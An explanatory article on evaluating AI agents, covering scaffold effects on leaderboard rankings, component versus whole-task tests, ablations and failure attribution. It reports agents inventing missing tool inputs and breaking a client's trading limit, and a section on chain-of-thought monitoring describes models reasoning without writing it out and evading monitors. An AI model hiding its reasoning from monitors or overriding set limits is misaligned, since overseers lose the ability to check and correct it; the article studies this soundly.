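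GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100.00%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it reached this score only with the adapted scaffold. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard scaffold, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapted scaffold. Claude therefore leads by about 9 points when both models use the standard scaffold, but trails GPT by about 2 points on the *Results* page.

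The same list shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but both the model and the scaffold changed between those results. With the standard scaffold for both, the new model still scored 62.7%, up from 7.8% for the old one, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the model too little credit.

### How two models swap places

A small invented example shows how to separate these influences. Two models each attempt the same tasks with two scaffolds.

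| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| Average | 66% | 58% | 62% |

Model A beats the other model by 8 points with scaffold 1 but loses by 16 with scaffold 2. It loses by 4 on average across the two scaffolds, but wins by 4 if each model uses its better scaffold.

Each score is the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction:

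$$s_{ma} = \mu + M_m + A_a + (MA)_{ma}$$

The overall average is 62. Model A averages 2 points below that and scaffold 1 averages 4 points above it, so without an interaction model A would score $62 - 2 + 4 = 64$ with scaffold 1. It scored 70, and the other 6 points are the interaction, meaning how well this model and scaffold suit each other. The variance of the four scores is $2^2 + 4^2 + 6^2 = 56$. The model accounts for 7% of it (4/56), the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 64%.

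Tasks, runs and graders also add variation to scores. An evaluator can estimate how much comes from chance between runs by repeating the same model, scaffold and task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) did this with 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The evaluator can estimate the graders' share by having two of them mark the same trajectories. A grader who is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, but one who prefers a particular model's style can change the ranking.

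Similarly, a task that is equally hard for every model doesn't affect the ranking, but a model-by-task interaction, in which the gap between models varies from task to task, can. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of bookings and 50% of cancellations, and model B on 70% and 80%. If bookings make up 80% of the benchmark, A wins by 82% to 72%. If they make up 20%, B wins by 78% to 58%. Adding more tasks in the same proportions makes each score more precise, but the winner still depends on the proportions the designer chose.

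### When more tasks don't help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to a larger set of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs and 13 scaffolds. They asked how far a ranking of models would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. Their measure, the reliability of the ranking, is a property of the test and not of any agent:

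$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_a n_i}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ and $\sigma^2_{MI}$ are the variances of the model-by-scaffold and model-by-task interactions, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance, including chance differences between runs. The numbers of scaffolds and tasks are $n_a$ and $n_i$. A value of 1 means the ranking contains no error of this kind.

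If the variances are 4, 2, 10 and 20 in that order (invented values), then two scaffolds and 50 tasks give $R = 4/(4 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.74$. An infinite number of tasks would remove the last two terms but raise $R$ only to 0.80. Adding two more scaffolds and keeping the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.83.

The real data follow this pattern. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have added at most 0.097. Online Mind2Web had the lowest reliability, which would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. But when Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, because differences due to the scaffold then count as part of what the test measures. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which product to use can therefore still be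 a poor guide to which model is better.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. For Online Mind2Web, the figure was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). They suggest spreading tasks across more benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

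### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

ARC Prize defends the common scaffold because it gives every model the same information through the same minimal interface, so no company gains from settings that its competitors lack. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself which notes to keep. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize gave the same defence of standard conditions when OpenAI published its higher scores in July.

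OpenAI objects that an identical scaffold can still put one model at a disadvantage. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes that reasoning tests them in a condthat ChatGPT's users never encounter. The objection is strong because the common scaffold in the invented example could be either 1 or 2, and that choice would determine which model scored higher.

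Using the best scaffold for each model avoids that problem, but finding the best one requires a search, and a company will usually search harder when the model is its own. A higher score may then reflect more engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, notes that measuring frontier capability requires using leading products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce.

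Testing every model with the same scaffold shows which does best under one stated set of conditions. Testing each model with its own best scaffold shows what it can achieve with good engineering, which is what a buyer choosing between finished products needs to know, provided that the developers had similar tuning budgets and the costs are reported. Neither method shows which model is better across scaffolds in general, which requires running every model with several scaffolds and reporting how much the ranking changes. ARC Prize now publishes both of its scores for ARC-AGI-3 with the scaffold labelled, so readers can at least compare scores obtained in the same way.

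Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested. If an airline picks an agent for its high score and then rewrites the prompt or adds a refund tool, the airline needs to test the affected parts again.

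## What do separate tests of reasoning, tool use and memory leave out?

A component test isolates one ability by supplying everything else correctly. For example, an airline that adds a refund tool to its agent could test the new tool calls on their own before the agent serves customers. A tool-use question might already contain the reservation number, and a memory question might include the old conversation. Such tests are much simpler to run and grade than whole tasks, but in a real run the agent has to find or produce those inputs itself.

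### Tool use: one call or many

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely cited tests of tool use. In its simplest items, the model reads a request and some function descriptions, then writes a call. For the request "cancel reservation 4F7K2P", the right answer might be:

`cancel_reservation(reservation_id="4F7K2P")`

The grader parses this text into a syntax tree to separate the function's name from the names and values of its inputs, then compares these parts with the accepted answer. It doesn't have to run the function, so the same method works for thousands of functions in several programming languages. Some items need several calls, in sequence or in parallel. BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none is suitable.

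Other BFCL tasks have several turns, and the effects of earlier calls determine which later calls are right. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, reports that leading models are consistently strong on single calls but do substantially worse when they have to track state across turns, decide whether to call a tool at all, or complete a long sequence of calls. The review relies on the 2025 BFCL paper for this comparison and gives no scores, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

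One likely reason for the gap is that the single-call item above includes the reservation number, while a customer who types "cancel my flight" leaves it out, so the agent has to look it up or ask. Albayaydh and colleagues describe another benchmark, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing input instead of asking the user.

A correctly written call can also be the wrong action. The insured customer might ask to move her flight to next week, which the fare rules forbid. The agent can only learn this by looking up her ticket and reading the policy. A single-call test item includes neither, so the test would give full marks for a correctly written call that moves the flight.

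### Memory that arrives but goes unused

LongMemEval gives a chat assistant a long history of conversations and asks questions about it. Some questions test whether the assistant uses the latest version of a fact that has changed, and others test whether it declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench gives the agent material in instalments and also tests whether it can learn from that material and forget selected parts.

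In these tests, the question shows the model that it needs its memory and roughly what to look for. But when the customer asks the airline's agent to change a flight on Wednesday, nothing in her message suggests searching for a remark about a doctor. An agent could answer "What did the customer's doctor tell her?" correctly every time and still refuse her request without checking its notes.

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined what happens to a memory after the agent receives it. They ran an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs from the previous section. The tasks ran in roughly historical order, so that notes from one could help with later ones. They tested the agent without memory and with each of three memory systems. MemGovern is a fixed library of past repairs that the agent can search. Mem0 extracts notes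 from earlier tasks and inserts some of them at the start of each new one. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles and an index of saved procedures to every model call.

Xu and colleagues recorded the exact text of each delivered memory entry, everything else the model could see at that moment, and what the agent did afterwards. A second language model then judged whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether this helped. The judge was not allowed to count an action as use just because it agreed with the entry, since the agent might have learned the same thing from the bug report or done it anyway. For example, coding agents usually run the tests, so a note to run them gets credit only if some specific detail links the action to the note. A program also checked that the judge had read the necessary parts of the trajectory in full.

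| Memory system | Tasks solved | Extra cost per run | Relevant share of delivered entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | | |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 (one of two settings) | 72.8% | 38.1% | 1.4% |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | 293.2% | 28.5% |

The differences in success are smaller than the variation between repeated runs without memory, which succeeded 71.8% to 75.0% of the time. Success rates alone therefore don't show that any of the three systems helps or is better than the others, but the systems behaved very differently. MemGovern produced more than ten times as many helpful entries per million tokens as either of the others. TencentDB's high share of relevant entries comes mostly from one block of general principles that it repeats in every call.

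All three systems had problems with retrieval, but the agent also ignored between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries, depending on the system. Some of the ignored entries repeated what the agent already knew, but about half of those in MemGovern and Mem0, and 90% in TencentDB, contained something new. Of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or had an unclear effect. A test of retrieval would have given credit for many entries that didn't influence the agent.

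Success rates also hid the effects of the memories the agent did use. The agent still failed in 23.2% of the runs where a memory helped, and it succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs where a memory did harm. About two thirds of the runs where a memory helped were on tasks that the agent solved every time without memory, so the memory could not have raised its success rate on them.

This is good evidence that delivering a memory is different from using it, but weaker evidence that memory systems are useless in general. A SWE-bench task comes with a bug report and the full code, so an agent can usually find what it needs without remembering anything. At the chat desk, the customer's Monday remark is available only from memory unless she repeats it. The findings about individual memories also depend on a language model's judgement, and the model could not determine the effect of 213 of the 714 entries.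 Still, Xu and colleagues cite VibeMemBench, a benchmark whose tasks were chosen because earlier experience had helped with them. Even there, memory systems failed to beat an agent without memory in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### Reasoning without tools, and reasoning without writing

A typical test of reasoning alone gives the model mathematics problems to solve without a calculator, a search engine or the ability to run code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter version in which the model cannot write out any working either. In that version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models that AISI tested had only managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

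A mathematics problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so a model can do very well on such problems and still fail to check a customer's insurance.

Reasoning is also hard to test entirely on its own. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3, which looks like a reasoning test, when the scaffold deleted the model's earlier reasoning. That lower score partly reflects how well the model performs without access to that reasoning.

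Evaluators can also read what the model writes while it works, often called its chain of thought. They could check each step and see where a run went wrong if this were a complete record, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is.

The steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. This happened even though nothing in the setup encouraged the models to hide their reasoning. A grader who marked only the written steps would have failed many correct answers.

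Secondly, models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predicted unseen text better after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Other parts of training, such as reinforcement learning, could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

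A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also discusses looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing the next word and so can do more computation without writing it out. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, though Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the connection between looping and hidden reasoning as an open question.

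Suppose the agent at the chat desk writes "basic economy, insured", then "offer a cancellation". It may have applied the health rule without writing it down, or it may have guessed. A grader who deducts a mark for the missing step could penalize an agent that applied the rule, but one who ignores the gap could reward a lucky guess. Even a written mention of the rule wouldn't prove that it affected the decision.

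Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. One of its methods changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the reasoning reveals the change's influence on the answer. These comparisons are noisy, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter for cases in which noise dominates. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also cites evidence that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they cannot do without writing out their reasoning. But models can do increasingly more without writing it out, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring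 possible are weakening.

### Four abilities at 95% each

If an agent scores well on each component test, how often should we expect it to complete a task that needs all the tested abilities?

Take 100 tasks, each requiring reasoning, tool use, memory and collaboration, and suppose that each ability succeeds on 95 of them. If all four fail on the same five tasks, the agent completes the other 95. If each fails on a different five, there are 20 failures and the agent completes 80. In general, if ability $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ abilities, then

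$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i$$

These bounds hold however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the joint success rate is $0.95^4 = 81\%$, close to the bottom of the range. It would be higher if the same difficult tasks caused several abilities to fail, which seems likely in practice.

The range of possible success rates for a whole task widens quickly as the task gets longer. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds between 50% and 95% of the time, or about 60% if the steps fail independently. With 20 steps, the range is 0% to 95%, so an evaluator can infer almost nothing about the whole task from the step scores without also knowing how the failures are related.

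Even these wide bounds hold only if the evaluator measured all four abilities on the same tasks and under the conditions of the joint run. Component tests use separate tasks with clean inputs. In a real run, each step takes its input from other steps, so the joint success rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(M, R, T, C) = P(M)\,P(R \mid M)\,P(T \mid M, R)\,P(C \mid M, R, T)$$

Here $M$, $R$, $T$ and $C$ stand for success at memory, reasoning, tool use and collaboration. The second factor is the chance that the agent reasons correctly given that it has retrieved the right note in this run. The reasoning test instead measured how often the model reasons correctly from facts that a test designer has set out neatly.

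The agent might retrieve the customer's note along with a dozen irrelevant ones, in the middle of a long conversation. If it reasons correctly from this material only 70% of the time and the other factors stay at 95%, joint success is $0.95^3 \times 0.70 = 60\%$, well below the supposed minimum of 80%, even though every component score was accurate.

Agents can also exceed the upper bound, because they sometimes recover from their mistakes. A tool may reject a wrong reservation number, which lets the agent correct it, and an agent that misses the note can ask the customer why she wants to cancel. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of the failures in each ability, each effectively succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent then completes $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ of tasks. In a real example from Xu and colleagues, an agent followed a procedure saved in its memory for a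 different bug and went to the wrong part of Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. It tried to reproduce the fault there, found that the cause lay elsewhere, and fixed the right file.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that an agent that does well on parts of a task does not reliably complete the whole task. They cite TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent plans a multi-day trip under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often.

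An agent can meet most individual constraints and still fail most plans. If a plan has ten independent constraints and the agent meets each one 70% of the time, only 2.8% of its plans will meet them all. TravelPlanner therefore shows that scores for individual constraints are a poor guide to complete plans, but a low joint score doesn't by itself show that handling the constraints together is a separate difficulty. The same is true of ComplexMCP, where the best agent made most of the required changes but completed a much smaller share of the tasks.

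Work on the "compositionality gap", which Albayaydh and colleagues also cite, is better evidence that combining answers is a separate difficulty. The gap refers to questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each of the smaller questions they consist of. Albayaydh and colleagues report that larger models had not closed this gap.

Many of the figures in the review are now out of date:

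- GPT-4's 0.6% on TravelPlanner is from 2024. The review itself reports about 10% for a later reasoning model, o1-preview, and about 65% for the best system that used external programs to check its plans.
- The review puts leading coding agents at 50–60% or more on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. The agent that Xu and colleagues tested solved 73.0% without any memory, with a minimal scaffold and at a cost of less than half a cent per run.
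- Its figures for long tasks, including a success rate below 10% on those that take people more than about four hours, come from a 2025 study of earlier models.

In their review, Albayaydh and colleagues also repeat the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's weakly supported claim that higher reasoning effort usually reduced accuracy. Their choice of papers probably makes agents look worse than they are, because they looked for papers that analysed errors or questioned a benchmark's validity. They also describe improvements, mostly on short, narrow and well-specified tasks.

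The November results show that the gap persists for memory, at least in coding, where a late-2026 agent often received relevant information and did not use it. For planning and tool use, we can't tell from the old scores how large the gap is in current models. To measure it, an evaluator would have to test a current model on whole tasks, then on the individual steps of those same tasks with correct inputs supplied, and compare the results.

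### What component tests are good for

Component tests are cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost almost $2 per run on average, while a single-call item in BFCL needs one model response and an automatic comparison. A developer can afford to run thousands of such items after every change to a prompt or tool description. Component tests are also easy to repeat, because their inputs are fixed and they don't involve a simulated customer whose behaviour varies between runs.

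Separate tests can also narrow down a fault. If the airline's agent keeps cancelling the wrong reservations, the developer can run a few hundred single-call items to check whether it miscopies identifiers even when they are supplied directly. If it does, the developer has found a cause, and if it scores perfectly, the developer should look at how the agent finds the identifiers. A low component score is usually more informative than a high one, because an agent that can't do something with clean inputs will rarely manage it with messy ones unless the run gives it a chance to recover.

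Finding a specific fault also makes it easier to fix. Albayaydh and colleagues found that giving agents more tools, context or reasoning effort had mixed results, while training aimed at a well-diagnosed weakness was considerably more likely to help. For example, models with safety training were much less likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Xu and colleagues traced 7 of MemGovern's 10 harmful entries to two stored cards, and acting on either card did harm every time. A developer could delete or rewrite both cards, even though MemGovern's overall success rate did not show that they were faulty.

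## How can the abilities be tested together and a failure still be traced?

A joint test is realistic because the agent has to find the note, check the insurance, write the call and brief the refund agent in a single run. But each run gets only one mark. If the airline's agent succeeds on 60% of such requests, the score doesn't show whether the other 40% failed because of missed notes, wrong calls or bad decisions, so the airline doesn't know what to fix.

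Evaluators have two main ways to trace a failure. An ablation compares the agent's results with and without one part, such as its memory, while everything else stays the same. A process measure scores what happened during a run, such as how many tool calls were valid. τ-bench's score, by contrast, is an outcome measure because it depends only on how the run ended.

### An ablation with two parts

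Suppose the airline tests four versions of its agent on the same requests. All four can chat and cancel bookings. Some also have tools for looking up insurance, and some have notes from earlier chats.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance tools | 40% | 45% |
| With insurance tools | 55% | 75% |

On their own, the tools add 15 points and memory adds 5. If these gains simply added up, the agent with both would succeed on 60% of requests. It succeeds on 75%, and the other 15 points are the interaction:

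$$I = s_{TM} - s_T - s_M + s_0 = 75 - 55 - 45 + 40 = 15$$

Here $s_0$ is the success rate without tools or memory, $s_T$ and $s_M$ are the rates with tools alone and memory alone, and $s_{TM}$ is the rate with both. The 15 points come from using tools and memory together. A remark about a doctor is much more useful if the agent can confirm that the customer has insurance, and the insurance record is more useful if the agent knows why she wants to cancel.

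The contribution of memory therefore depends on which agent the evaluator starts with. It is 5 points if they add memory to the bare agent and 20 if they remove it from the complete one. Removing the tools from the complete agent lowers its score by 30 points. The two losses add up to 50 points, although the complete agent scores only 35 points higher than the bare one.

One way to divide the 35 points is to average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. This average is called the Shapley value, and here it gives the tools 22.5 points and memory 12.5. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules. The values add up to the full 35 points but don't show how the tools and memory interact, so it is better to report all four success rates as well.

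Interactions also take more runs to detect than simple differences. With 100 independent runs per version, the standard error is 7.0 points for the gain from tools alone and 9.6 points for the interaction, so even a 15-point interaction could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs per version, the interaction's standard error falls to 4.8 points.

Each extra part doubles the number of versions. Four parts need $2^4 = 16$ versions, and running each version four times on 100 tasks would take 6,400 runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, that would cost about $12,000. Removing one part at a time needs only five versions, but it can't separate a part's own effect from its interactions with the other parts.

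*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the subtraction no longer isolates memory if the model, prompt, tasks, token budget or scoring changes at the same time. Such changes can be hard to avoid. For example, tool descriptions use up tokens before the agent starts work, so adding tools under a fixed budget leaves less room for everything else.

### When more parts make an agent worse

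In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 22% with tools alone and 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding planning and memory to those three lowered the score to 24%. An evaluator who had compared only the version with tools alone and the version with all five parts would have concluded that the other four parts hardly mattered.

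The effect of a part also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 (out of 1) but raised the larger Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.369 to 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the versions Liu tested scored almost the same. Most of these comparisons come from a single run of 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

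The same experiment also provides evidence that interactions can be modest. A formula that added up the separate effects of the five parts explained 92% of the variance in the small model's HotpotQA scores. Adding terms for pairs of parts made its predictions worse for combinations left out of the fitting. However, much of that 92% reflects whether the agent had tools, since versions with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. An evaluator with a small budget could reasonably start by removing one part at a time, then test every combination of the few parts that matter most.

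Gains are hard to interpret when scores are near 0% or 100%. If tools alone and memory alone each raised success from 60% to 85%, adding their gains would predict 110% for the two together. Since success can't exceed 100%, the measured interaction would be negative even if the two worked perfectly well together. *RPMS* (2026) tested rules and memory in a simulated household. Together they raised success by 23.9 points with Llama 3.1 8B but by only 11.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 98.5% and could hardly have gained more.

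### LiveMACEBench: thirty days of paper trading

*LiveMACE* presents LiveMACEBench, a benchmark that combines simple ablations with process measures. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks with pretend money at live prices. Each account started with $10,000. The agents made decisions every four hours, and nobody reset an account after a bad trade.

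The base agent had ten fixed tools. Each of the four variants changed one thing:

- The tool-use agent could search for and use 295 more tools.
- The memory agent could save lessons and look them up in later rounds.
- The rule-following agent received a ranked list of trading rules, including a 15% limit on any single asset.
- In the collaboration variant, a manager consulted up to five specialist agents, and another agent carried out the trades.

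Each variant had its own ability score. An LLM judge determined 55% of the tool score by marking whether the agent chose relevant tools, used them efficiently, gathered enough information and reasoned faithfully from the results. The rest came from programs that checked, for example, whether calls were valid. The memory score came entirely from LLM judges, which marked whether the agent searched at sensible moments and used what it found. Programs calculated the main rule and collaboration scores.

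The table counts how often two models swapped places from one daily ranking to the next.

| Variant | Swaps in return ranking | Swaps in ability ranking | Best return | Best ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 21 | 0 | Grok-4.20 | GPT-5.4 |
| Memory | 19 | 5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Grok-4.20 |
| Rule following | 19 | 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
| Collaboration | 29 | 2 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

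The ability rankings were much steadier, but this is weaker evidence for the scores than it might seem. Each ability score is a running average, so after 25 days one more day barely moves it, while a jump in prices can change the value of a whole account overnight. Stability suggests that a score measures a lasting trait of the agent, but that trait may not be useful. For example, a running average of each agent's message length would probably be steady too.

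In the tool-use variant, Grok-4.20 had the highest return (7.79%) but the lowest tool score (0.760). GPT-5.4 had the highest tool score (0.894) and returned 5.73%. GPT-5.4's lead in tool score depended partly on how the score was weighted. The judge gave Qwen3-Max higher marks on average, but GPT-5.4 scored higher overall because its searches returned more relevant tools.

Counting searches or entries would have been a poor way to measure memory. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times in the month but stored only one entry, a lesson not to buy bitcoin or ether near their recent highs. Because a "recent high" moves with the price, the lesson kept applying, and the agent usually concluded that it had nothing new to save. Gemini-3.1-Pro stored 93 entries but had the lowest score for using them.

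All five models lost less in their worst hours with memory than without it, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.20 earned more. Some of the lower risk may come from trading less. In one episode, DeepSeek's agent with memory left $9,330 in cash after finding a lesson in favor of waiting, while the agent without memory held several cryptocurrencies.

The rule-following variant shows most clearly why process measures are useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, 5.77% and 5.74%, but DeepSeek followed all the hard rules in 87.7% of rounds and GPT-5.4 in only 68.2%. GPT-5.4's most common violation was breaking the 15% limit, which a client who had set that limit would want to know. A program checked compliance, so the difference doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

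The returns are weak evidence about ability. They cover one month, in which buying and holding made money, and each model had only one account per variant, so we can't tell how much was luck. LLM judges also make errors. A second judge ranked the four models in the same order on average, but its efficiency marks differed from the first judge's by more than 0.1 in about 31% of cases.

The tool-use and collaboration comparisons cover only four models because *LiveMACE* discards two runs. In Gemini's tool-use run, the simulator showed outdated holdings after a trade, and the agent repeated the trade several times. Grok's collaboration run broke down because the model kept requesting huge batches of nearly identical calls, including 1,363 in one response. Discarding Gemini's run makes sense, but a buyer would probably count Grok's as a failure because the model itself caused the breakdown.

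LiveMACEBench didn't test any variant that combined the added mechanisms. It measured the equivalents of the 40%, 55% and 45% in the airline example, but not the 75%. It therefore can't show, for instance, whether saved lessons would help an agent choose among 305 tools, or whether a team would follow the trading rules better than a single agent.

### The first invalid call

An evaluator can find some errors in a single run without a judge. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's tool calls one at a time from the run's starting state. For each call, a program checks that the tool exists, that the inputs have the right form, that any identifiers are available, that the necessary conditions hold and that the environment accepts the change. The replay stops at the first call that fails a check, which is where the run became invalid.

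In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It enters the person's phone number where the tool requires the contact's identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches by phone number, gets the identifier and deletes the contact. An outcome measure gives it full marks, while the replay records an error at the first call.

If $q$ is the share of runs with no invalid call, $s$ is the success rate of those runs, and $r$ is the success rate of the others, then

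$$P(\text{success}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,r$$

Rezaeian and colleagues had Llama-4 Maverick follow an unchecked plan on 200 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Only 10 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190 runs, 138 succeeded, which made the overall success rate 74%. So 93% of the successful runs had recovered from an invalid call.

With GPT-5.4, the agent succeeded on 94% of the same tasks whether or not a model had checked its plan beforehand. But 94% of runs with a checked plan had no invalid calls, compared with 47% of runs with an unchecked one. The two versions would get the same outcome score. The difference may not matter if a rejected call has no consequences, but it does if each one uses a paid service or alerts a staff member.

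The method is less useful on the airline and shop tasks. On 164 tasks from τ³-bench, GPT-5.4 without a plan succeeded 43% of the time, although 95% of its runs had no invalid call. About 87 of its roughly 94 failed runs therefore contained only valid calls, so replaying them revealed no error. One likely reason is that the tools don't enforce every rule in the policy. An agent can also fail by leaving out a necessary call. Checking plans beforehand didn't consistently improve results on these tasks either.

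### The step that caused the failure

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), traditional programs report an error at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, and the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later. At the chat desk, an agent might skip the notes at step 2 and refuse the customer's request at step 9, with no tool call rejected in between.

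Researchers often define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In *CodeTracer* (2026), human annotators start from the failed software test and work backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision led to the problem. *DeFA* (2026) instead uses a language model to map how errors spread through the run, then judge whether a correct action was possible at each suspect step and would have rescued the run. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the team reports the resulting count at step 19. Both DeFA and the human annotation identify step 16 as the decisive step.

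Even people can disagree about such labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes them as costly and often ambiguous, and says LLM judges can be unreliable on long runs. Some apparent mistakes may be differences in labeling convention. *AgentAtlas* (2026) notes that some models seem to pick the step where an error becomes visible, while the answer key lists the decision that caused it.

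A more basic problem is that the judge only predicts what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that evaluators can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. They want evaluators to return to the moment in question, change one thing and run the agent again.

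In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) traces a failure by keeping the steps before a chosen point and letting the agent decide again from there many times. Shah cites an accuracy of only about 14% for LLM judges asked to name the exact step that caused a failure. That figure comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which tested older models on teams of agents, where the evaluator also has to find the agent at fault.

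Here is how the method might work on a failed run at the chat desk, with invented results:

| Agent decides again from | What it did originally | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Looked up the reservation | 12 |
| Step 2 | Skipped the notes and ruled out a cancellation | 12 |
| Step 3 | Told the customer no | 0 |
| Step 4 | Ended the chat | 0 |

Nothing was wrong with step 1. Rerunning from there helps only because the agent gets another chance at step 2. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the outcome, which is step 2 here. Finding that step took 80 reruns of one short conversation.

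Sometimes a run fails only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose it misses the note and also doesn't ask the customer why she is cancelling. Correcting either mistake would save the run, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the blame between them, the same average used to divide credit between tools and memory. In a simulated case where the total effect was 0.91, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one. The calculation therefore works when the causes are known, but Shah validated it only on simulated cases of this kind.

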